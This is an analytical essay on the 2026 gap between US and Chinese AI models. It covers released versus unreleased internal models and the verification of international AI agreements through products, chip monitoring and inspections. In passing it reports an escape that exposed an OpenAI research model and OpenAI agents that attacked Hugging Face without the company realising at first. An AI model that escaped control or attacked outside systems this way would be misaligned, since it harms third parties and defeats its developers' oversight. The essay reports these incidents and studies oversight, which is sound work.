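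British tests of hacking gave similar figures. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the best American models. On another test it never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

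Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between Chinese and American models. On its Capabilities Index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Its separate four-month figure for open-weight models compares open models with closed ones from any country. The distinction made little difference in the spring of 2026, because the strongest open models were Chinese and Epoch AI scored Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 higher (151.6) than Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus (149.1), which Alibaba offered only as a service. If Chinese developers stop publishing the weights of their best models, the open-weight gap will overstate how far China is behind.

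The estimated gap between US and Chinese models can depend more on the choice of index than on the choice of model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a commentator's analysis, puts Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. The commentator prefers Epoch's index because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, which also does not account for how hard each test is. Epoch's score for Kimi K3 was preliminary and came from only a few benchmarks.

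More recent estimates of the gap differ. In October Bloomberg Intelligence said Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3 per cent is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, and it can't be converted into months. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Epoch's estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The article suggests the gap could reach nine months.

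| Comparison | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and US models, June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Open and closed models in hacking, mid-2026 | AI Security Institute, in Clark | 4–7 months |
| Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
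| Kimi K3 and US models, July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | 6–7 months |

Most of these measurements were taken when a strong Chinese model had just launched, which is when the gap is smallest. If a Chinese model is six months behind at release and the next one comes out three months later, the gap grows to nine months before dropping back to six, and averages seven and a half. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The best estimate of the overall gap between released models in late 2026 is probably six to eight months, with a somewhat smaller gap in hacking, at least until the autumn.

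### Which models the comparisons contain

In May, CAISI said its chart compared the most capable "publicly released" American and Chinese models. It left those words out of its July chart, and the results table included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on the hardest hacking test, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 21 per cent for GLM-5.2.

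CAISI also tested the two countries' models under different conditions. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers. It used the American models through cloud services, in versions unavailable to ordinary customers, with outer safeguards such as request filters switched off. It did not remove the refusals trained into any of the models.

These choices suit a comparison of national capability, because the filters hide abilities that the United States has, but they don't suit an estimate of what a foreign customer could do with the products. CAISI's figures also cover an earlier stage of release for American models than for Chinese ones, since no Chinese model in the table was available only to selected partners.

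It is unclear whether the American trend line includes Mythos Preview. CAISI fits the line to "frontier" models from o1 onwards, and defines a frontier model as one more capable than any the country's developers had released before. Mythos Preview is almost certainly capable enough, but CAISI doesn't explain whether giving a model to partners counts as releasing it.

Adding Mythos Preview to the top of the American list would not change the six-month figure for GLM-5.2, because CAISI got that figure by matching GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2. It would change an estimate of the gap based on the two trend lines, because the American line would be steeper.

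This is why it helps to distinguish two kinds of gap. The figures in the table all give the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about nine to fourteen months. The forward-looking gap is a forecast, so it is less certain, but it takes the leader's best model into account.

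### From released models to internal ones

In months, the earlier formula for comparing two countries' internal models becomes

internal gap = *G* + *L*(US) − *L*(CN)

Here *G* is the gap between the two countries' released models, and *L*(US) and *L*(CN) are their internal leads. If *G* is CAISI's figure of eight months, the American lead is three months and the Chinese lead is one month, the internal gap is ten months. If the Chinese lead is six months instead, the internal gap is five.

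The formula treats a month of progress as equal in both countries. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's models gain 13.8 points a year on Epoch's index, OpenAI's 14.3 and Anthropic's 25. If Moonshot had an unreleased model six months ahead of its products, that model would score 6.9 points higher than they do. OpenAI would need nearly six months to gain that much, but Anthropic only a little over three, so the formula might need to count six months of unreleased Chinese progress as three.

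The gap between released models and each country's internal lead, meaning how far its best internal models are ahead of its released ones, must also be measured for the same ability. The released-model gap in hacking was about four months in June, but the American internal lead is probably longer in hacking because developers keep hacking abilities out of their products. If that lead were six months and the Chinese lead were one month, the gap between the best internal models would be nine months. For general ability, a released-model gap of six months and internal leads of three months and one month would give a gap of eight. The best internal models may therefore be further apart in hacking, even though that is where Chinese products look closest.

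An analyst must also avoid counting the same lead twice. Suppose the best American product is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, a restricted model is two months ahead of that product, and the best internal model is another month ahead, for a total lead of nine months. Someone who starts from the restricted model's eight-month lead should add only the last month. Adding the internal model's full three-month lead over the American product would give eleven, because it counts the restricted model's two months twice. Anyone who uses CAISI's July results therefore has to know which American models the gap refers to.

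The largest uncertainty is how far Chinese developers' internal models are ahead of their released ones. If China's released models are six to eight months behind American ones, American internal models are two to four months ahead of American releases, and Chinese internal models are up to three months ahead of Chinese releases, then the gap between the two countries' internal models is five to twelve months. If the released gap is eight months and the American internal lead is three, Chinese developers would need a model eleven months ahead of anything they had released to match the American internal models. Among American models whose dates are known, OpenAI's o1 took the longest to reach the public, at most ten months.

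The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* makes a similar correction. It starts from a lag of under two months between Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.6. It then points out that Anthropic already had Mythos in February and guesses that Moonshot released its model within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The comment estimates the true gap at about six months, a figure that depends heavily on the guess about Moonshot.

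One result suggests that Chinese products can quickly catch up with a particular ability of a model used inside an American company. Willison quotes Anthropic's security testers, who ran several models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal hacking benchmark. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, about six months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. If the testers ran each task once, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, so Mythos Preview's lead could easily be chance. But both models nearly always failed these tasks, and Mythos Preview may be much further ahead on slightly easier ones.

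### What is known about unreleased Chinese models

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) calls China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. Chinese developers certainly have unreleased models, as does any company that is training a successor to its current model. In July Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's best models, "including those yet to be released", as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) puts it. The report does not indicate how good the unreleased models are.

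No public measurement of a Chinese internal lead seems to exist. Outsiders know the exact day staff got access to Mythos Preview, and a comparable date for one leading Chinese model would allow a first estimate. Until one is available, the number for the Chinese lead in the formula is based on reasoning about incentives.

Until the summer of 2026, those incentives favoured quick release. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their weights but won trust and users around the world. A company behind the frontier also gives away less by publishing, since its strongest rivals already have something better. scaling01 says that American laboratories test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add another month to the gap. A reasonable guess for that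 period is that Chinese companies' unreleased models were about one month ahead of their released ones.

Since then Chinese developers have begun to hold back more. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but delayed the weights because of the hacking risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights.

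All three companies let customers use these models, so they count as released and don't increase the Chinese internal lead. But they are harder to test, because an evaluator can't retrain a hosted model and the developer can see the questions. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, they could run only a selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted it.

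A different problem arises when a developer releases a deliberately weakened model. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer can leave hacking material out of the training data, in which case a stronger version may never have existed. It can also train a capable model first, remove the ability afterwards, and possibly keep the original. Even an evaluator who downloaded the released weights would then underestimate what the company has. If K3.1 Pro turned out to be better than Kimi K3 at most things but worse at hacking, the drop in hacking ability would give a minimum for how much Moonshot had removed.

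A delayed release doesn't always mean that a company is withholding a finished model. Z.ai has reportedly pushed back its release calendar because the United States tightened the rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres. If the resulting chip shortage held up training, the company had no finished model to use internally in the meantime.

Official restrictions could lead developers to withhold more models. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Developers would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of a large model that passed any one of three thresholds: 10^26 operations of training, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The draft defines the top-ten threshold so loosely that it could cover many models. Deploying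 such a model on servers abroad would count as an export.

The ministries set up an interim registration system without waiting for the final rules. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A social media account affiliated with state television said that foreigners could still use controlled models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. American evaluators would then still be able to use these models but might not be able to download them.

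The draft may shrink the Chinese internal lead for a few months, and the lead could grow afterwards. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk sees as an incentive for companies to rush out large models before the rules become final. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source technology may get automatic licences, in which case the rules might change little. It also reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, which would be well above the threshold.

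In May a group of Chinese legal experts discussed a stricter system that would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to use within China. An official court journal published a summary of the discussion, but the system was only a proposal. If Beijing adopted it, China's best models would be unreleased by law, and the gap between American and Chinese released models would be a much weaker guide to China's position.

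The published gap measures leave out models that Chinese state or military laboratories train for their own use, because CAISI and Epoch can test only models they can access. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a proposed ban on exporting high-performance AI agents used in defence or core government systems, and another on exporting models trained on the country's "core data". The ministries evidently expect such systems to matter, but the proposed bans don't show how capable the systems are, or whether they run on the same models that companies such as Alibaba sell.

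The computing needed for a much stronger secret model is easier to estimate. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have used 10^26 operations in training, and that the largest used about 2 × 10^25. Under the assumptions used earlier for GPT-4o, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 111 million chip-hours, or 50,000 H100s for three months. At $2 an hour that is $222 million, slightly more than Z.ai spent on outside computing in the year before its share listing. The Chinese state could easily pay for it, but would have to take the chips from companies that are already short of them.

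Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many Americans fear a secret Chinese advantage even though evaluations consistently show China behind. Evaluations of released models can't refute that fear, but her evidence about resources is more useful: Chinese laboratories lack advanced chips, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Under those conditions, a lead of two or three months could go unnoticed abroad, but a lead of eleven months would require a breakthrough that left no sign in the company's products.

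### What Beijing can learn about American models

The leading American developers kept their products out of China before June 2026. That month, the American government ordered that no foreign national should have access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. In early July, only "trusted" American organisations had access to Mythos, according to The Straits Times.

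For part of June, nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, even though it had been released, so no foreign government could test it. This was new for American allies. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by four American companies, finds that Britain had never waited for a model that ranked highest on Epoch's index. It suggests that American security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

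Chinese developers have still found ways to use American models. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through distillation, The Korea Times reports. Several Chinese companies dispute that they rely on it. Distillation trains one model on a large number of another model's answers, so a company that can collect those answers can also measure how good they are. It works only on models that the company can reach, and if answers on a subject are filtered, the new model learns little about that subject. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, so Chinese developers may now see less of its products than they did in the summer.

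Beijing can also use American evaluations. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57 per cent on one public hacking benchmark and 66 per cent on another. A Chinese developer can run its own unreleased models on both and compare the results with CAISI's, without access to Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the model with its outer safeguards switched off, so the comparison is better than one a Chinese tester could make by buying Fable 5. The settings would have to match, since the number of attempts and the amount of computing affect such scores. The comparison is impossible for PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

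Restricting Mythos does not seem to have led Beijing to underrate it. Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said publicly that China needs a Mythos of its own. Anthropic had announced both the model and the reason for withholding it, so Beijing knew which model to pay attention to. Officials who can't test a model may also overrate it, particularly when the company describing it has an interest in making it sound impressive.

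The two governments are therefore each missing a different number in the formula. Beijing can ask Chinese companies for the Chinese internal lead but has to estimate the American one from system cards, risk reports and leaks. Washington can ask American companies for the American lead but has little besides incentives and hardware to estimate the Chinese one from. If Beijing puts the American lead at two to four months and Washington can only narrow the Chinese lead to between zero and six months, Washington's range for the internal gap is three times as wide as Beijing's, even though Washington has much better access to the other side's products.

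## What this means for agreements between states

Two governments that distrust each other might agree to limit AI if each could check that the other kept its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that without such checks, a state that restrains itself risks falling behind one that does not. Testing the other side's released products is the easiest check because it needs no inspectors. How much these tests can confirm depends on what the agreement limits.

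### Checking four kinds of rule from products

Suppose two states agree that their companies will not release any model above a certain level of hacking ability. Each state can detect violations by buying or downloading the other's released models and testing them. But the agreement does not cover internal models, so a state could comply fully while its developers' staff used something far stronger.

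Negotiators would still have to settle some details. Each state would have to guarantee the other proper access, because Chinese testers can't readily buy the leading American products and a company could quietly serve foreign accounts a weaker version. If the rule doesn't count restricted releases, a company could give a forbidden model to hundreds of partners. The states would also have to decide whether the limit applies to the product or to the underlying model. Claude Fable 5 might pass because its filters block hacking, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights, would fail. Testers can check a filtered product only by trying to get past its filters, and even if they fail, someone else may succeed later.

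A ceiling on capability is stricter, since it forbids developers to have a model above the limit even if they never sell it. Products can prove that a state has broken such a rule, but they can't prove that it has complied. Let *C* be the ceiling, and let *P* and *d* stand, as before, for the capability of the best released model and the internal lead. If *P* is above *C*, the state is in breach. If *P* is below *C*, the state complies only if

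*d* ≤ *C* − *P*

and its products don't reveal *d*.

Products far below the ceiling still give an observer some assurance that a country is complying. If a country's best product is ten months of progress below the ceiling, and no plausible estimate of its internal lead exceeds six months, the country is complying and will be for about four more months. This assurance disappears as the products approach the ceiling. Washington would find the rule easier to check than Beijing would. If the two states set the ceiling just above the best American product, Chinese products would be six to eight months below it, which is more than an ordinary internal lead. American companies, with internal models perhaps two to four months ahead of their products, would probably be in breach from the first day, and Beijing could not detect the breach from the products.

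A pause in training is hard to check from model releases. A company may release models for months after a pause that it finished training beforehand, so a new release does not prove a breach. OpenAI may have had o1 for up to ten months before releasing it, so an observer might have to wait most of a year to rule out that a new model was trained before the pause. A lack of releases does not prove compliance either, because a company can train models without releasing them.

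According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, and may extend the delay. The company still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports, so a foreign ministry that counted releases would not have seen the delay.

States might instead agree to slow down. Suppose they agree that time horizons should double every eight months instead of every four. A country that ignores the agreement would pull ahead of the agreed path by an eighth of a doubling each month. If evaluators can measure a time horizon only to within a factor of two, they would need ten months to detect the violation, eight for the gap to reach a factor of two and two for the release lag. A more careful country could release models on the agreed schedule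 while training at the old rate. Its released models would appear to comply, but after a year its internal lead would have grown by six months of progress at the old rate.

Released products give the least evidence of compliance when an agreement limits the use of AI for AI research. Anthropic has adopted such a limit for itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), its staff must wait 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier to do research on future models, except for safety work. Dario Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. If a company broke such a rule on the tenth day, foreign testers who later bought access to the model could measure its abilities but would not learn which experiments the company had used it for. A typical 2026 model also stays internal for roughly 60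 to 90 days, so the waiting period would be over or nearly over by the time they could buy access.

Unusually fast progress might be indirect evidence of a breach. But METR needed Anthropic's internal scores and computing records to conclude that the company had sped up, and faster progress has several possible causes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on detecting unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use, including in AI research, to future work. It suggests that licences built into the hardware might one day detect forbidden code when a model runs.

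### How long a breach stays hidden

For an observer who relies on released products, detection time is the time from the breach to the release plus the time needed to evaluate the model. Suppose a company gives its staff a model above an agreed ceiling on 1 January and releases it on 1 March. If foreign evaluators need two weeks to test it, they can report the breach in mid-March, two and a half months after it began. If the company never releases the model, they have nothing to test and cannot detect the breach this way.

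Two weeks is a little optimistic for an evaluation. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and CAISI published its assessment in July, so the evaluation took between two and six weeks. The rest of the delay depends on when the breach begins, which differs between the rules. The table assumes three months of training, two months of internal use and two weeks of testing.

| Rule | The breach begins with | Time until release | Earliest detection |
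|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | General release | None | Two weeks |
| Ceiling on capability | First internal use | Two months | Two and a half months |
| Pause in training | Start of training | Five months | Five and a half months, if evaluators can date the training |
| Limit on AI research | First forbidden use | Up to two months | Never, from the product alone |

Even a government that detects a violation promptly will be late to respond. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.5 in the two and a half months that evaluators take to report on a model. A company that brings a new model into use every three months would by then be two weeks from the next one, so any protest would concern a model that the violator was about to replace.

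These figures apply to a company that releases the forbidden model as it would any other product. A state that broke an agreement on purpose would keep the model off the market, or let the company sell a version weak enough to appear compliant. American developers kept Mythos Preview, Model 2 and GPT-6.1 Astra from general release in 2026 even though they had no treaty to evade. Two and a half months is therefore a reasonable estimate for a careless violator but far too short for a determined one. To catch the latter, an observer would need evidence other than products, such as a leak or an escape like the one that exposed OpenAI's research model in July.

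### Whether limits on release push models inside

Stix and colleagues note that some AI experts see internal use as a possible loophole in existing laws. An agreement that limited only releases would create the same loophole between states. It would make strong models expensive or illegal to sell but leave companies free to use them in their own work. Suppose a model earns money for six months before a better one replaces it. A testing requirement that delays its release by two months costs the company a third of its sales, but its staff can use the model during the delay. If the delay is six months, the company has little reason to release the model at all. A foreign observer would see weaker products and might conclude that the agreement was working.

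Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, responding in September to Amodei's call for slower development, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Safety rules that companies impose on themselves can also keep capabilities from the public. Business Today mentions the option of offering advanced systems only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications. A foreign tester with access to such an application could try the model only on the tasks its developer had chosen.

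The usual reply is Buck's argument that competition for customers forces companies to release their best work quickly. If he is right, a rule on releases would miss that work only briefly.

Much of what companies did in 2026 supports the reply. GPT-5.6 reached customers within about three months of internal testing. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while its rivals were calling for restraint. Anthropic released two new Claude models in the same month that it delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he considers six weeks a large sacrifice, he is unlikely to hold back a good product for a year.

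However, companies have been willing to leave out of their products the abilities that an agreement would probably limit. For example, Anthropic sold Fable 5 but filtered its help with hacking and AI development. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for general ability but weak for hacking and AI research. OpenAI's mathematics model was also still unreleased at the end of November.

A better test may be under way at Anthropic. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. If it ends the hold within weeks under pressure from Google and OpenAI, that would be good evidence for the reply. If the hold lasts, Anthropic's staff could be using models that nobody outside can buy while its revenue comes from older ones.

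The reply also assumes that companies are free to sell their models. Under a limit on releases, a model above the limit can't earn anything from ordinary customers, so the prospect of that revenue can't lead a company to release it. Defenders of the limit could answer that companies would then have less reason to train such a model, which is probably true of smaller developers. Z.ai, for example, could recover the cost of a training run as expensive as GPT-4.5's through internal use alone only if the model made the company's yearly spending on outside computing more than two and a half times as productive.

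A limit on releases would deter the largest companies much less. At OpenAI, the same run would pay for itself if the resulting model made the company's 2026 computing 0.7 per cent more productive. A run costing ten times as much would need a gain of 7 per cent. The limit would therefore tend to stop the companies with the least money from training strong models, while the richest would still have internal models that outsiders could not test. State laboratories don't depend on sales, so they would have no reason to change anything.

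### What other checks would reveal

A declared list of models would be a simple addition to watching products. Each state would name every model its developers had trained above an agreed size, released or not, and give the date of first internal use. If it added scores on agreed tests, the other side could estimate the internal lead instead of guessing it. The list would also have to include models like o1, which developers make by training an existing model further, because a size threshold alone would miss them.

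A dishonest state would leave its most important model off the list, and the other side could not detect the omission by reading it. But the list would make a later leak more serious. If the United States had submitted one in early March 2026 and omitted Mythos Preview, Fortune's story at the end of that month would have been evidence that the country had broken a treaty, not just news about a coming product.

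States could also require notice whenever a model crossed an agreed capability threshold. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before giving it to staff, so a company can evidently run some tests before wide internal use. A notice at that point would arrive two months or more before a foreign tester could buy the model. But the notice would depend on the developer's own tests, which may be saturated, and on its definition of the threshold. A treaty would need either a fixed definition, which could go out of date within a year, or a joint body that could revise it.

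Inspections on demand would let one state send people to check another's data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, accept that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Inspectors with access to a data centre's records could find an undeclared training run. They would be very unlikely to find a finished model, because two trillion parameters at two bytes each take up four terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. Running such a model for thousands of employees takes many chips, so inspectors have a better chance of detecting its use than of finding a stored copy.

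Monitoring the chips themselves would go further. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for verifying that developers follow rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, which an inspector could later retrieve. The developer would keep enough information about every training run to prove how it produced the weights in the snapshot. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly collect a large number. The system would not affect consumer devices.

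Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If an undeclared run uses a share *f* of a country's chips, and inspectors retrieve the snapshots from *s* chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one from that run is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

Suppose the country has 10 million chips and the run uses 100,000 of them, or 1 per cent. Checking 300 chips would then detect the run 95 per cent of the time, provided that every chip in the run had saved a snapshot and nobody had tampered with the chips.

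Because this system tracks training, it would cover models that their developers never meant to release. It would close the blind spot better than any other proposal here, but it is not ready. The developer's proof relies on a new variant of proof of learning, the unsolved problem of showing convincingly that a given training process produced a given model. The sample also includes only chips that inspectors know about, and estimates of how many chips a state could hide run to hundreds of thousands. Even a working system would show only that the other side had made a permitted training run, not how capable the model was, so a state would still have to estimate the internal lead.

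Resident evaluators would learn the most about capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls giving evaluators employee-like access the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, could use internal records to check whether researchers had kept to the 14-day rule, which no one could tell from a product.

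METR does not work for the Chinese government, however, and a treaty would need evaluators whom both sides trusted. Even some Americans doubt the independence of the existing ones. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article, argues that funding and personal relationships tie the AI safety organisations that would do the auditing to Anthropic and its founders. The article gives no evidence that these ties have changed an evaluation. But a Chinese official would have at least as much reason to ask who funds the evaluators, and an American official would ask the same about a Chinese team. Both sides might accept joint teams or evaluators from a third country.

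Whistleblowers could reveal a model that most of the other checks would miss because the developer had left it off its list and trained it at a hidden site. If 500 people know about such a project, and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.995^500, or 92 per cent. If each person's chance is 0.02 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10 per cent. Legal protection, a safe way to make contact and perhaps asylum could make each person more likely to report, and employees in China would need them most. A state that distrusted its own staff could refuse to allow any of these measures.

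*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds that it is not clear enough how to combine such checks so that they cover one another's weak points without creating new ones. If their failures were unrelated, three checks that each miss half of all breaches would together miss only one in eight. But inspectors and chip monitors would both start from a list of known data centres, so a hidden site would defeat both. Whistleblowers could report a site missing from that list, so they would add more than a third method that relied on it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends exercises in which a team tries to evade the checks. Such exercises are an inexpensive way to find shared weaknesses before a treaty depends on the checks.

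### Objections from secrecy and security

All of these checks except watching products give a rival some access to things that companies and governments want to protect. The most serious worry is that a foreign inspector, or someone who has bribed one, could copy weights or learn how a developer trains its models. Diario TI reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, which suggests that even a company that takes security seriously would struggle to host visitors safely. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei's proposals for American law would have official testers try to break a company's protection of its weights and algorithmic secrets.

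Shavit's design addresses part of this worry by keeping the developer's models, data and training settings confidential. Ideally, the inspector would learn only whether a training run followed the rules. That would be enough for a treaty on training, but a ministry would learn little about the other state's AI capability. Companies have more to lose by accepting checks that reveal more about capability. Even Anthropic, which invited METR in, withheld some confidential information from the evaluators and did not let them share some of what they learned with their readers.

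Some governments might also prefer that a rival not learn how capable their models are. If Beijing found that American internal models were a year ahead, it might spend more on catching up, or it might decide that it could not catch up and bargain more seriously. Washington could react in the same two ways to an unexpectedly strong Chinese model. Nobody has good evidence about which reaction is more likely. The argument for openness is stronger when each side overestimates the other, as Chinese officials may have done with Mythos, because accurate information would then reassure both.

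Military models are a further problem because neither state is likely to declare the systems in its weapons programmes. China's draft export rules already treat AI agents in defence as a category to protect. If an agreement exempted military models, a government could easily hide a commercial model by having a defence laboratory take it over. If the agreement included them, it would require a kind of access to military sites that states seldom grant. A narrower treaty, covering only training runs so large that few laboratories could afford them, might be easier to sign, but it would miss improvements made by training an existing model further.

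### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has publicly accepted any limit on its models. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely, though the Chinese one calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

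Neither announcement mentions internal models. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would have to share through it, or when it would start.

The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about what should count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Under Triolo's version, the United States would have had to report something like July's attack on Hugging Face if the victim had been Chinese. It probably would not have had to under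 Chan's, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

Either way, the channel could reveal an internal model only after the model had done something wrong. It also could not carry a warning until the developer had noticed the incident, and OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. California already requires confidential reports on internal models, but those go to the state government, which has no duty to inform Beijing.

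On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would cover methods for testing models that are still internal, but not the test results. The phrase "before their release" also may not apply to a model like Model 2, which its developer never plans to release.

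Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid limits. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

The companies' proposals go further than the diplomacy and do cover internal models. In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to admit embedded evaluators. He then asked democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of AI and, as a last step, to seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He noted that compliance with such an agreement would be difficult to verify. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks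 whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, according to Diario TI, and regulators could block training or internal use as well as release. Amodei also wants an agency to set capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching improvements in safety, but he proposes no values for them.

Such a law would give Washington much more information about American internal models, but none to Beijing unless the US government chose to share it. Amodei rejects a full stop because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips. To Beijing, an offer to slow down together while the United States keeps its advantage in chips could look like a plan to preserve the American lead. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of racing to the front to set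 an example also induces other companies to race, and a state that races could have the same effect on other states.

OpenAI's proposal comes closer to giving states a number they could write into a treaty. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He also wants them to evaluate each next-generation model and challenge its safety case by the time they first use it. Both ideas apply to a model before anyone sells it.

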